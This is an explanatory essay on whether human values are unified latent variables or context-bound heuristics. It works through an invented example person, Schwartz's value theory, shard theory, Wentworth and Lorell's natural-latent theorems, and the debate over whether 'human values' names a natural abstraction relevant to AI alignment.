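# Human values as stable latent variables or as context-bound heuristics

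## What the two views claim

Human values are what people consider good, important or worth pursuing, such as honesty, security or freedom. Psychologists measure them with questionnaires, economists infer something close to them from choices, and lawyers speak of statutes that embody them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) hope to build systems that learn them from human data. These practices suggest that behaviour, speech and institutions express one underlying thing, but scholars disagree about whether it exists.

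On the latent-variable view, one underlying set of values explains what people say, choose and do, and each of these observations reveals it. A latent variable is a quantity that researchers do not observe directly but infer from what they do observe, as they infer intelligence from test scores. In the strict version, the observations must be independent of one another once the values are known (mediation), and each observation, or each bundle of them, must be enough to recover the values (redundancy). On the context-bound view, values are many separate influences on choice, each triggered by certain contexts, with no single object behind them.

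Everyday usage tends to assume the first view. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI safety researchers often describe the harm AI models do, from toxic speech to unauthorised actions, as models being "misaligned" with human values. That description assumes there is something definite for a model to be misaligned with, and on the context-bound view it is unclear what that would be.

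### One person, described twice

Ruth, an invented example, is a surveyor who tells her friends the truth even when they would rather not hear it. Every month she claims expenses for twenty miles she did not drive. When a family on her street lost their home in a fire, she gave them £300, and in the same week she threw away an appeal from a charity that treats malaria abroad. If someone asks what matters to her, she sincerely answers "honesty and kindness".

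Someone who holds the latent-variable view will look for one ordering of priorities that explains all this. Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, the most widely used in psychology, suggests one. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) distinguishes benevolence, which is concern for the welfare of people one often has personal contact with, from universalism, which extends to all people and to nature. It lists "honest" and "helpful" under benevolence. If Ruth ranks benevolence high and universalism low, that would explain why she is candid with friends, gave to the family and was indifferent to the appeal.

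The expense claim is harder to explain. Perhaps Ruth's benevolence does not extend to anyone as remote as her employer's accounts department. Or perhaps she does not regard the padding as dishonest, since everyone in the office does it and the mileage rate is stingy. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, argue that a value can motivate an act only if the person believes that the act is an instance of the value. They gave 1,724 people short descriptions of behavioural choices, which were worded neutrally, as furthering a value, or as hindering it. How strongly participants' values predicted their attitudes and intentions, and in which direction, depended on whether they believed the behaviour served the value. Intentions about hypothetical cases can differ from actual conduct, but the result makes it look ordinary that Ruth can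 rank honesty very highly and pad her claim without feeling any conflict.

The latent-variable view is flexible enough to fit almost any conduct after the fact. If Ruth had deceived her friends and filed scrupulous claims, a different ordering of values and a different belief would have explained that too. The view therefore needs to make predictions in advance: Ruth should be loose with a distant insurer, honest with a client who becomes a friend, and more careful with her mileage if a colleague convinces her that padding is lying. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) defends inferences of this kind. People value many things as means to other things they value, so an observer who knows some of a person's values can infer others without having seen any relevant behaviour. That is how we know that other people would not want some large catastrophe that has never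 happened. This example gives the view less support than it seems to, because everything Ruth cares about would count against a catastrophe even if her concerns were unrelated. The harder cases are those in which her concerns conflict.

The context-bound description leaves out the ordering. Ruth is candid with a friend across the table because candour with friends has gone well for her over many years. In an office where everybody rounds up, the month-end expense form triggers a different habit. She can see the burnt house from her window, but the charity's appeal looks like any other junk mail. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short note from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarises one theory of this type, by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, in which past rewards build up "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards. On such an account, Ruth's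 answer about honesty and kindness is itself a response to being asked, and it need not describe what produces her other responses.

Ruth may still be entirely predictable both at the table and at her desk, but an observer can no longer justifiably infer her behavior in one setting from her behavior in the other.

Both views can explain why Ruth acts differently in different places. For Schwartz, a value's contribution to an action depends on its importance to the person and its relevance to the action, so a person with fixed priorities will behave differently where different values are at stake. The two views disagree about changes in circumstance that leave the stakes for every value the same, such as whether Ruth files her claim on paper or on her phone. Such details should matter little on the latent-variable view but can matter a great deal on the context-bound view.

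Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, models a related contrast between values tied to particular settings and a goal pursued in all of them. In his model, people start with basic values, which are inherently rewarding or punishing experiences, and learn contextual values, which predict those rewards in particular settings. From these the brain selects an ultimate value, the goal that does best across all settings, and pursues it everywhere. In Rigoli's example, Alexander the Great weighs conquest, philosophy and luxury, and conquest has a 0.7 probability of being the right choice. In the palace, drinking would bring reward with probability 0.6 and rallying the nobles for war with probability 0.4. Alexander rallies the nobles anyway, whereas he would drink if his values were context-bound. The figures are illustrative, but the model shows that learning tied to context could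 still produce unified values, so evidence about how people acquire values does not by itself settle how those values are organised.

### Value, preference, attitude, trait and heuristic

Psychologists usually define a value as a conception of the desirable that applies across situations and guides people's choices and judgments. The idea of a value as a conception of the desirable goes back to the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn, whose wording Kilmann (2018) reprints alongside competing definitions. One of these, by Stuart Dodd, counts as a value anything that someone desires or chooses at some time. Ruth illustrates the difference between the desirable and the desired, since she wants the extra mileage money but would not defend wanting it. In Schwartz's theory, values differ from norms and attitudes because they apply across situations.

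A preference is a ranking of one option above another. According to the encyclopedia article *Values Theory and Research*, economists attribute value to objects and preferences to people. We can know that Ruth prefers giving £300 to her neighbours over giving it to the malaria charity without knowing why.

An attitude is an evaluation of a particular object or situation, such as Ruth's distrust of charities that write to her. A trait is an enduring tendency to think, feel and act in a consistent way. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, distinguishes traits from values by how people use them. People may explain an action by a trait, but they appeal to a value to justify it. For example, Ruth's bluntness is a trait, while her belief that friends deserve the truth expresses a value. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that responds to a few cues and ignores everything else, such as "help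 when you can see who needs it".

The standard definition of a value settles part of the dispute in advance. If a value must apply across situations, then on the context-bound description Ruth has attitudes, habits and heuristics but no values. Shard theorists use the word "value" without that requirement. Neither usage is evidence about Ruth. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) takes a third position, that values lie mainly in webs of linguistic association. People build up these webs socially, and the webs are only loosely coupled to innate drives, though they can drive behaviour on their own. On this view, Ruth's "honesty" would be real in her mind and closely tied to how she talks and thinks about friendship, but perhaps hardly at all to mileage.

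### Three separate claims

People who speak of "human values" often fail to distinguish three claims. Personal unity is the claim that one person's values form a single system. Sharedness is the claim that all people have the same set of values. Conceptual unity is the claim that the phrase "human values" refers to one thing. Any of them can be true while the others are false.

Suppose Ruth does have a thorough ordering of values, with benevolence at the top. Rigoli's paper opens with three people who lived for other things: Alexander for conquest, Anthony of Egypt for closeness to God, which he sought alone in the desert, and Socrates for philosophical argument. Each of the four may have a coherent value system. But if those systems have nothing in common, sharedness is false, and "human values" is only a list of what various people pursue.

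Now suppose instead that everyone has Ruth's habits, candid with friends and careless with expense forms, but nobody has an ordering behind them. Sharedness is then complete, but personal unity is absent. Conceptual unity can also fail if a pollster uses "human values" for the ideals people profess and an auditor uses it for what they do with expense forms.

The claim that people share values also has a weak and a strong reading. Milton Rokeach, whose work Schwartz built on, held that all people have the same 36 values and differ in how they rank them. By that standard, Ruth shares her values with a donor who sends half his income abroad, though the two would never agree about where the £300 should go. Sharing values in this sense does not settle most practical disagreements. Steinert also cites research which found that values differed more between individuals within a society than between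 societies.

Something can have conceptual unity without the other two, as trees do. *Alignment By Default*, an essay on whether AI systems might pick up human values as a by-product of learning to predict the world, describes a tree as a pile of "organic spaghetti code" but says "tree" is an excellent concept because it summarises whatever about a tree matters at a distance. Human values might likewise be a heap of heuristics that once served genetic fitness, and "human values" might still be a good concept. Ruth and her neighbour could then have different bundles of habits, and "human values" would pick out a recognisable aspect of both, as "branching pattern" does for an oak and a pine. The essay's author has since narrowed the claim to the things that people value, and has left open whether it applies to values themselves.

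### What each view leads one to expect

Five kinds of evidence bear on the matter: choices, conduct, stated values, change over a life, and law.

If one set of values lies behind Ruth's choices, she should rank the same options in the same order however an experimenter puts the question, apart from some noise. On the context-bound view, her ranking should change with the question, because she forms it partly while answering (psychologists call such preferences "constructed"). Walasek and Brown (2023) give a reason to expect this. They deny that people have a universal scale of value, and propose that people compare options only by some "covering value", which may reflect their goals, motivations or current state. Ruth may favour the family when she thinks about loyalty and the malaria charity when she thinks about lives saved per pound, with no further scale to decide between them. Walasek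 and Brown link this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for merging several rankings of three or more options into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem is usually applied to voters' rankings, but a person with several covering values would face the same problem, and her choices would be somewhat inconsistent however carefully she thought.

The two views differ on how well one of a person's acts predicts another. On the latent-variable view, people who pad their claims should also be more likely than others to shade the truth elsewhere, at least among those who regard both acts as dishonest. On the context-bound view, people should behave consistently when the same situation recurs, but their behavior in one situation should predict little about their behavior in another that shares only the word "honesty" with it. Researchers can fairly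 use the qualification about how people regard the acts only if they ask about it beforehand. A defender who adds it after finding a low correlation makes the latent-variable view unfalsifiable.

If Ruth is reporting an underlying set of values, the values she states should stay much the same whoever is listening. *Value Faces* (2026) observes that methods for detecting values in text recover a single profile per person. It instead asks which values a particular relationship brings out, a question that assumes less. Even so, a difference between the values Ruth expresses to her mother and to her manager would not refute Schwartz, since a relationship can activate some values and not others. To refute him, the differences would have to go beyond what the relevance of each value explains.

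An older survey result can be read as support for either view. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart's four-item scale separates materialists, who put economic and physical security first, from postmaterialists, who put freedom and self-expression first. Clarke and colleagues, whom Schwartz cites, found that replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many respondents counted as materialists. The jobs item produces more materialists when unemployment is high, and the prices item produces more when inflation is high. Schwartz treats this as a fault in the scale and advises researchers to avoid items tied to particular conditions. Someone who holds the context-bound view can treat it as a finding about the respondents, and can add that a questionnaire without such items gives stable answers partly because its designers removed the items that gave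 unstable ones.

If a person's values form a unified system, they should change together over a lifetime. When security becomes more important to someone, compatible values such as tradition should also become more important, and opposed values such as hedonism should become less so. Steinert reports that almost all studies of change over the life course find this pattern. Finnish students showed it after the September 11 attacks, though only briefly. Bardi and colleagues followed police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who moved to Britain, and found that people's values shifted to fit their new circumstances, most of all after migration. The coordinated pattern favours the latent-variable view, while the shift to fit circumstances is what one would expect if values depended on context. Studying migrants who return home would be a sharper test, because their old values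 should return if values are context-bound, whereas any new priorities they have acquired should persist if values are stable.

Law is the most indirect evidence of the five. Steinert describes Schwartz's position that a culture's value orientation is a latent feature of the society, not of individual minds, and that researchers must infer it from institutions, norms and practices. If so, laws on unrelated subjects should fit one set of priorities. On the context-bound view, a legal code should look more like a collection of responses to particular problems. Ruth's case gives some support to this view, because a court could punish her for lying about her mileage but would take no interest if she lied to her friends, which she refuses to do. A defender of the latent-variable view may reply that legislators care about honesty everywhere but stay out of friendships to protect privacy. Like the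 earlier suggestion that Ruth does not see padding as dishonest, this reply needs independent support. On Schwartz's account, even a perfectly coherent body of law would reveal only the society's orientation, so inferring Ruth's own values from it would also require the premise that individuals share that orientation.

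## Latent variables and the natural latent test

The claim that one set of values lies behind everything Ruth does is too vague to test. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give conditions that are precise enough to test. They developed them to work out when two observers who predict the same events with different internal concepts, such as a human and an AI or people from two cultures, can be sure that one observer's concepts translate into the other's, rather than to study values. The conditions, mediation and redundancy, are both claims about how much uncertainty remains after an observation, so both need a unit of uncertainty.

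### Entropy

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about an unknown quantity. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin before it lands, which a single yes/no question resolves. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. For anything with two possible values, one of which has probability p, the formula is

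H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X. When it is zero, X determines Y. The mutual information of X and Y is how much seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero when the two are independent.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable Λ is a natural latent of the observations X₁, X₂ and so on if it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation holds if the observations are independent of one another given Λ, so that someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. Mediation can hold approximately, and with two observations its error is the mutual information that remains between them once Λ is known. Redundancy holds if each observation Xⱼ alone leaves almost no uncertainty about Λ, that is, if H(Λ | Xⱼ) ≤ ε for a small error ε.

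The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Anyone who measures one region of the gas knows the temperature of every other region, and the molecules in well-separated regions share no other information. Some variables meet only one of the conditions. The exact position of every molecule in one region is a mediator, but it can't be determined from the other regions. Whether the temperature exceeds 50°C can be determined from any region, but it is not a mediator, because two regions above 50°C still share an exact temperature that it doesn't specify.

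Rolls of a die with unknown bias are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly, but a single roll reveals very little about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell therefore treat the first 500 rolls as one observation and the next 500 as another. Either half gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, so redundancy holds approximately. Bundling observations like this is often the only way to get a natural latent. Their earlier essay *Natural Latents: The Concepts* shows that three flips of a biased coin have no natural latent. A flip carries at most one bit, so any latent recoverable from the first flip would have to amount to that flip's outcome, which the other two flips do not reveal.

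The companion essay *Natural Latents: The Math* uses a weaker form of redundancy, in which an observer can recover the latent after ignoring any one observation. It also distinguishes the latent from a tally. Someone who knows the exact number of sixes in a thousand rolls, and has seen all but one roll, can work out whether the remaining roll was a six. So the rolls are not independent given the count, though they are independent given the bias. Similarly, the exact percentage of Ruth's acts that were honest is not a natural latent over those acts, even if a disposition behind them is.

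### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that a mediator M determines a redundant variable R, where M and R need not be the same variable.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Suppose that M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and that an observer can determine R from either of them alone. Once M is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of R determined from X₁ is independent of the value determined from X₂. But the two values always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. R therefore has just one possible value for each value of M.

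The approximate version adds up the errors:

H(R | M) ≤ (mediation error) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

M may not fully determine R because X₁ or X₂ does not quite determine R, or because X₁ and X₂ share information that M does not contain. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a short commentary, proves the theorem from standard entropy inequalities, whereas Wentworth and Lorell use diagrams.

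In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (whether heads or tails came up more often), then repeats this. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because seeing only the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The uncertainty is small because the second batch predicts the median poorly only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which Carol considers about 6% likely. With an error of 0.058 bits for each batch, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines its own median exactly, the bound falls to 0.058 bits.

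### Uniqueness and translation

Suppose Λ is a natural latent. Because Λ is redundant, every other mediator determines it, so anything else that explains the connection between the observations contains at least as much information. Because Λ is also a mediator, it determines every other redundant variable, so it contains all the information that an observer could learn from any one of the observations, whichever it was. Two natural latents over the same observations therefore determine each other and carry the same information in different forms, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. When the conditions hold approximately, each leaves only a little uncertainty about the other.

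The translation result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ and each explain the connection between the two with a latent variable that mediates. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent, which is a legitimate though unhelpful mediator because nothing about X₁ remains to be explained once X₁ is known. He could also choose X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's whichever he chose, each observation must determine it alone, which is redundancy. A reader of the post announcing *Natural Latents* noted that the result also depends on the assumption that Alice's latent mediates. Without it, she could use a constant, which is a function of any latent because it contains no information.

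Suppose a psychologist and a priest predict Ruth's conduct equally well, and each can explain how her acts are related. If her values are a natural latent over her conduct, both must include those values in their accounts, whatever words they use. Otherwise, the two could predict her perfectly with concepts that don't translate into each other.

### A disposition behind many acts

Let V be whether Ruth is disposed to be honest, and suppose an observer initially thinks "yes" and "no" equally likely. Each of her acts is honest or dishonest and matches V with probability p, independently of her other acts given V, so mediation holds exactly. If an honest act or a "yes" counts as +1 and a dishonest act or a "no" as −1, the average act given V is (2p − 1)V, and the correlation between any two acts is (2p − 1)².

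| Chance that an act matches V | Correlation between two acts | Uncertainty about V after one act | Chance that the majority of 25 acts matches V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.47 bits | over 99.99% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.72 bits | 99.96% |
| 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.93 bits | 94% |

At p = 0.65, an observer who sees Ruth return a lost wallet learns almost nothing about V, because 0.93 bits of uncertainty remain. The theorem is also uninformative for single acts, since it bounds the uncertainty that another mediator could leave about V at twice that amount, or 1.87 bits, and V has only one bit to begin with. A bundle of 25 acts leaves about 0.22 bits, and larger bundles leave less. The correlation between the majority verdicts of two 25-act bundles is 0.77, compared with 0.09 between two single acts. A low correlation between single acts is therefore no evidence against a common disposition until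 someone has checked whether bundles agree.

Bundling does not work in every case, however. Suppose Ruth has three separate settings, one for friends, one for forms and one for appeals by post, each fixed by an independent toss of a fair coin. Each act matches the setting for its context with probability 0.76. Two acts then have a correlation of 0.27 if they share a context and zero if they don't. If the three contexts are equally common, a researcher who picks pairs of acts at random will find an average correlation of 0.09, the same as in the bottom row of the table.

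Bundles distinguish the two cases. Someone who watches 25 of Ruth's acts among friends will almost certainly identify her setting for friends, but will learn nothing about her setting for forms. Bundles from different contexts are independent, however large they are. A constant therefore mediates between them, and by the theorem that constant determines any redundant variable. So any variable that an observer could recover from every bundle, to within an error of ε, has an entropy of at most 2ε, which means it carries almost no information when ε is small.

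The list of all three settings mediates perfectly among all her acts, but a bundle from one context reveals only one setting and leaves two bits of uncertainty about the other two, so the list is not redundant and fails the test. On the context-bound view, human conduct is normally like this. Each heuristic is real and an observer can learn it, but learning them all yields only a list of separate heuristics.

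### Partly connected contexts

People may well fall between these two extremes, with settings that are connected but not identical. Suppose Ruth's setting for friends and her setting for forms agree in 90% of people like her. Observing more of her acts in each context will make that setting certain, but knowing one setting will still leave some doubt about the other. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) works out this case for a pair of yes/no variables. Their mutual information is 0.53 bits. The simplest variable that fully explains the connection carries 0.87 bits, and two observers who each see one of the variables could both extract zero bits with certainty.

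A small amount of noise can destroy an exact natural latent. If one yes/no variable copies another perfectly, they have an exact natural latent of one bit. If a coin toss replaces the copy 1% of the time, their mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but they no longer have an exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell therefore need versions of their theorems that tolerate error, and proponents of the latent-variable view can claim at most that values approximately satisfy the two conditions.

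*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), a sequel by the same author, examines how small the errors can be together. It gives a rule that holds for any two observations and any latent. Each observation leaves a remainder, which is the information about the latent that the other observation would still reveal. The two remainders add up to the information the latent carries about the observations, minus the information the observations share, plus any dependence between them that the latent leaves unexplained.

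The same work finds that the exact bias of a die never becomes fully redundant across two runs of rolls, no matter how long they are. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a run of the same length. Adding Bob's rolls to Alice's halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which gives her half a bit of information however much data she already had. This problem does not arise for V, which has only two possible values, because enough acts make it practically certain which one is correct. But psychologists usually treat the importance of a value as a matter of degree, so two long records of a person's conduct should agree on roughly how much she values honesty and still leave some doubt about the exact amount. That seems harmless if a rough ranking is enough.

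### How factor models differ

Psychologists who infer values from questionnaires usually rely on a factor model. In the simplest version, each answer is a multiple of one common factor plus its own error, and the errors are independent of one another, which amounts to assuming mediation. The model does not require redundancy, which generally fails for single answers. If an answer has a correlation of 0.5 with the factor, knowing the answer removes only a quarter of the variance in the factor. A common factor can therefore fit the correlations between answers well even though no single answer or short set of answers comes close to revealing it.

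In the textbook case, where the answers are normally distributed and imperfectly correlated, the gap remains however many items are averaged into a score. *Two classical answers* shows that an exact mediator between two such answers always exists, but that nothing informative is exactly recoverable from both. Averaging more items does give a better estimate of the factor. As with the die, though, a second score of the same kind would still improve the estimate, and the information it adds rises towards half a bit as the scores become more reliable. Such a score is also already a bundle, and whether it mixes contexts depends on how the questionnaire's designers wrote the items.

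### What the result depends on

The result of the test can depend on how an analyst divides up the observations. Suppose Ruth again has three independent settings, but each observation is a whole year of her life, with plenty of friends, forms and appeals in it. Each year reveals all three settings, and the years are independent given the settings, so the list of settings is a natural latent even though nothing unifies it. A natural latent over years shows that Ruth is stable over time, which both views allow. To tell the views apart, an analyst must make bundles of observations large enough to average out noise, keep different contexts in separate bundles, and decide beforehand which contexts count as different.

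A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Math* raised a similar difficulty with three boxes of donuts. All three boxes have the same ratio of large to small donuts, but only two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. Another reader proposed splitting each donut into its size and its flavour, so that size has a latent common to all the boxes and flavour does not. In the same way, Ruth might have a general disposition to be tactful but only local dispositions to be honest. The same reader warned that, because nearly everything correlates with something, an analyst free to choose how to split the observations will almost always find some part with a common latent. The analyst would have to fix the split in advance, just as a defender of the latent-variable view has to ask beforehand which acts a person regards as dishonest.

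*The Math* also points out that a natural latent can be non-empty only if some combinations of observations almost never occur. So if V exists and the bundles are large, a record that looks plainly honest among friends should rarely go with one that looks plainly dishonest at the office. With 25 acts in each bundle and p = 0.65, the two majorities would still disagree in about 11% of cases, so conflict at that rate would not refute the view unless it persisted as the bundles grew.

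The translation theorem is fragile in a different way, because it requires that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that near agreement may not be enough. Alice is almost sure that a channel copies a million random bits perfectly, and Bob is almost sure that its output is unrelated to its input, but each gives the other's theory a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. Fifty bits of evidence, very few beside a million, would convert either of them to the other's theory, yet Alice's natural latent contains the whole message and Bob's contains nothing. It is unclear whether realistic observers ever differ in this way. Commenters thought it reasonable that such different theories should lead to different concepts, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a particular way of constructing the latent may limit the damage. They also withdrew a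 proof that whenever a looser, partly random natural latent exists, so does one that the observations nearly determine, and that question is still open.

A variable can pass the test without being a value. Ruth's accent would pass, since any long recording of her speech reveals it and it explains much of what the recordings share. *The Concepts* applies the test to the position of a chair, which one can work out from any of its parts, and to a country's laws, which one can learn from many different citizens, police officers and courts. A commenter on the same essay raises a problem closer to ethics. If any observer would arrive at the concept "good", they would also arrive at "seems good but is actually bad", so finding a stable variable in people's judgments does not settle which of the two it is. For example, the trait that Ruth's friends all reveal might be skill at appearing candid rather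 than candor.

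## What the phrase "human values" refers to

Ruth's conduct could have a natural latent that is not what people mean by "her values". John Wentworth addressed this question of meaning in *Alignment By Default* (2020) and in his replies to readers, some years before he and David Lorell published their theorems. His argument has four premises.

First, he takes people's actual values to be a pile of evolved heuristics, which concedes much of the context-bound view. Second, people also have a model of this pile, which differs from the pile itself. Ruth's rough idea of what she and her neighbours care about leaves out a great deal, perhaps including whatever goes on in her when she opens an expense form. Third, words refer to things through the speaker's model of them, so "human values" refers to the model. Fourth, the model is a good summary of the pile because it keeps whatever about one person's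 values is relevant to the values of people far away. We can guess something about how strangers in Peru treat neighbours in trouble from Ruth's gift to the family, but not from the fact that she gave it on a Tuesday.

Wentworth calls a summary of this kind a natural abstraction, provided that it does not depend much on what exactly counts as "far away". His main example is the tree. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest perfectly, but someone would still have to work out which molecules to call a tree. Yet neural networks trained only to predict tend to develop a neuron, or a simple pattern across several neurons, that responds to trees, and this happens across many designs and datasets. Wentworth infers that any learner too small to track every molecule needs the concept. He expected the same of values, though he was unsure how far the reasoning applies to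 properties of objects, such as a person's values, as well as to objects themselves.

As a quick check, he asks whether people can usually work out what a word means from a few examples, without a definition. He thinks "human values" obviously passes, but "evolutionary fitness" may not, since people usually get it wrong until someone defines it.

In 2020 he estimated a roughly 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would contain a simple representation of human values. He saw only a 10–20% chance that a system learning from human feedback would then use that representation instead of modelling how the feedback was collected, and about a 10% chance that the whole approach would work in the short term.

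### The things people value, and values themselves

At the end of 2021, Wentworth explained that his 70% figure was for the claim that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions, together with the general hypothesis that different learners arrive at the same abstractions. He raised his estimate to 85% or more. He said he was less certain whether values themselves are a natural abstraction, and gave no figure. By late 2022 he described himself as agnostic on that question and said the essay had badly explained the distinction between values and their inputs.

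Ruth and the donor who sends half his income abroad illustrate the difference between the two claims. Both understand what it is for a family to lose its home or for a child to have malaria, and an observer from almost anywhere could learn these concepts, but they disagree about where the £300 should go. The claim about inputs explains how Ruth can care whether her friends are really well, and not just whether they look well to her, even though "being well" is a concept in her head. She can do so because the concept refers to something real in the world. But the claim does not favour either view of values, because a habit triggered by a friend's presence requires the concept of a friend just as much as a ranking with friendship at the top does.

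Wentworth's change of position looks like a retreat as well as a clarification. The essay assigns its 70% to a representation of human values, and in his early replies he defends the concept of values, not the concepts of liberty or friendship. An argument about culture did most to make him doubt that values themselves are natural. People infer one another's values well when they share a background and much less well when they do not, which fits poorly with the idea that the concept is useful because it carries information to distant people.

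The doubt is partly about what "natural" should mean here. One participant in the 2022 exchange compared a sphere with the shape of a human body. Most alien civilisations would have the concept of a sphere, but none would think of the human shape unless they met us, and then they would soon need a shorthand for it. "Human values" is probably like the human shape. If so, a system that deals with people will form some concept of what they value, even if that concept has no special place among all possible concepts. The participant also said that there may be several valid answers to what a given person values, and several ways of combining the answers for different people.

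### Wentworth's accounts since 2024

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) compares human values to an invented object shown on television, the "squirgle". No squirgle exists, but the pictures of it are consistent, so a viewer can predict that a scratch on it will still be there later, and can discover features she had missed. In the paper's analogy, the screen is the stream of reward signals in a person's brain. The paper proposes that her values are "a thing" to exactly the extent that those signals can be described compactly as the product of one consistent valuation.

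On this account, people can be wrong about their own values. Someone who thinks he wants power at any cost, but recoils from trampling on people to get it, has learned something about values he already had. Ageing and parenthood can change values themselves, because they permanently change the reward signals. A drug rush is treated as a fault in the signal, much as a viewer blames the television when half the screen turns blue. A reader asked whether rats that find salt unpleasant until they are starved of it have changed their values or always valued a steady internal state. The reply was that the correct description is whichever one compresses the rewards better.

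Wentworth and Lorell stress that the signals might not compress in this way, in which case a sceptic would be right that people's beliefs about their values don't refer to anything. The 2020 view counted a pile of heuristics as values, but on this one, if the pile produces rewards that fit no consistent valuation, Ruth has no values to be right or wrong about.

Wentworth generalized the same condition in *What Is The Alignment Problem?* (January 2025). A farmer who wants his new hen to be third in the pecking order has a goal that makes sense only because hens form an approximately linear order. If pecking often ran in circles, there would be no third place, though a few circles would not matter. Wentworth argues that a good theory of the lower-level parts, such as shards, would not undermine the higher-level pattern either, because physicists kept the concept of temperature after they learned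 to model molecules. That argument is sound, but it shows only that shards and a unified pattern could coexist. Whether the pattern exists remains an open empirical question.

By November 2025 he was even more tentative, writing in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* that we do not know what human values are, what shape they have, or whether they are a thing at all. He suggested looking for them by imagining something and noticing how much yearning it arouses. He used "goodness" to mean roughly whatever messages people spread about what others should value. This is far from the psychologists' definition of a value as a conception of the desirable. On this account, extra mileage money is among Ruth's values if the prospect of it pleases her, but candour may not be if she tells friends hard truths only from a sense of duty. One commenter pointed out that he holds "help sick friends" as a considered value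 though the thought of doing their shopping merely annoys him. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that the contrast leaves out norms a person has made her own, such as a twelve-year-old's real enthusiasm for clothes she has seen on older girls. Wentworth answered that a borrowed norm does become part of someone's values once it arouses yearning by itself, rather than through a fear of disapproval.

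Two weeks later, Wentworth defended the vagueness of the phrase in *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug*. He was replying to *Don't use the phrase "human values"*, which had urged writers to specify whether they mean someone's current preferences, the preferences most people share, the preferences people would have after reflection, or moral goodness. Wentworth wants a term for something that is none of these, and uses "values" as a placeholder until he understands it. He also acknowledged that Byrnes had given compelling reasons to think Wentworth's account was not yet right. Using a placeholder is reasonable in the middle of an inquiry, but it isn't evidence that the inquiry will find something for the term to refer to.

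### Clear words for impossible things

One of Wentworth's readers noticed early on that a concept can pass the test of learning from a few examples even if nothing can satisfy it. For example, people readily grasp the idea of a voting rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions, although no such rule can exist. "Human values" could be another such concept.

Wentworth agreed that people can have natural concepts of things that cannot exist, but added that nobody should then find data supporting their existence. For example, no real electoral system will behave as though it met all the conditions. This seems right, and it limits what the quick test can establish. If strangers understand each other when they talk about Ruth's values, that is evidence that they share a concept, but only her choices and conduct can show whether the concept refers to anything real.

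### Too many candidates

The usual worry is that no natural abstraction corresponds to "human values", but *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* (Charlie Steiner, 2022) raises the opposite worry, that too many do. People have many ways of talking about people, each with its own building blocks, and more than one of these includes something called "human values". If any of these concepts is natural, it is just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and there may not even be sharp boundaries between them. Ruth's economist, her priest and her sister can each use a few examples to teach a newcomer what they mean by her values, and the newcomer will learn three different concepts.

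This is consistent with the result that two natural latents over the same observations determine each other. The economist looks at what Ruth pays for and the priest looks at what she confesses, so their observations differ.

One reply to Steiner is that naturalness comes in degrees. Some concepts are easier for most efficient learners to acquire, or have simpler representations in most good models of the world, and those are the ones an AI system would use. The writer guessed that the most natural candidate is a minimal model of what the various versions have in common. One reader objected that, on this view, a learner would acquire something other than the values we want it to have, and another asked what anyone could use the minimal model for. The economist, the priest and the sister might agree only that Ruth is fond of her friends, which leaves most of her decisions undetermined.

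Another reply uses the example of a robot whose designer wrote a goal into its program. The goal is no more visible in the robot's atoms than human values are in ours, and an engineer could ascribe different goals to the robot's subsystems, yet everyone knows what the designer means by "the goal I wrote". Steiner's answer, in effect, is that people have no such designer. The designer's phrase has a definite referent because of the robot's history, and evolution did not write down a goal for Ruth. In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* he says that nobody's values are written in code inside the skull, and that extracting values is "a theory-laden act of inference". An observer has to decide what counts as part of the person, and what to do when she says different things at different times.

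A related objection is that people who want different things will form different abstractions. If one person thinks good food is pizza and another thinks it is fish, they can both say "eat good food" and still mean different meals. Defenders of natural abstractions reply that what people want determines only which part of the world they study. Given a description of every particle in two orbiting bodies, anyone who looks for a simpler description will find the two bodies. They add that both diners can agree that they want something tasty.

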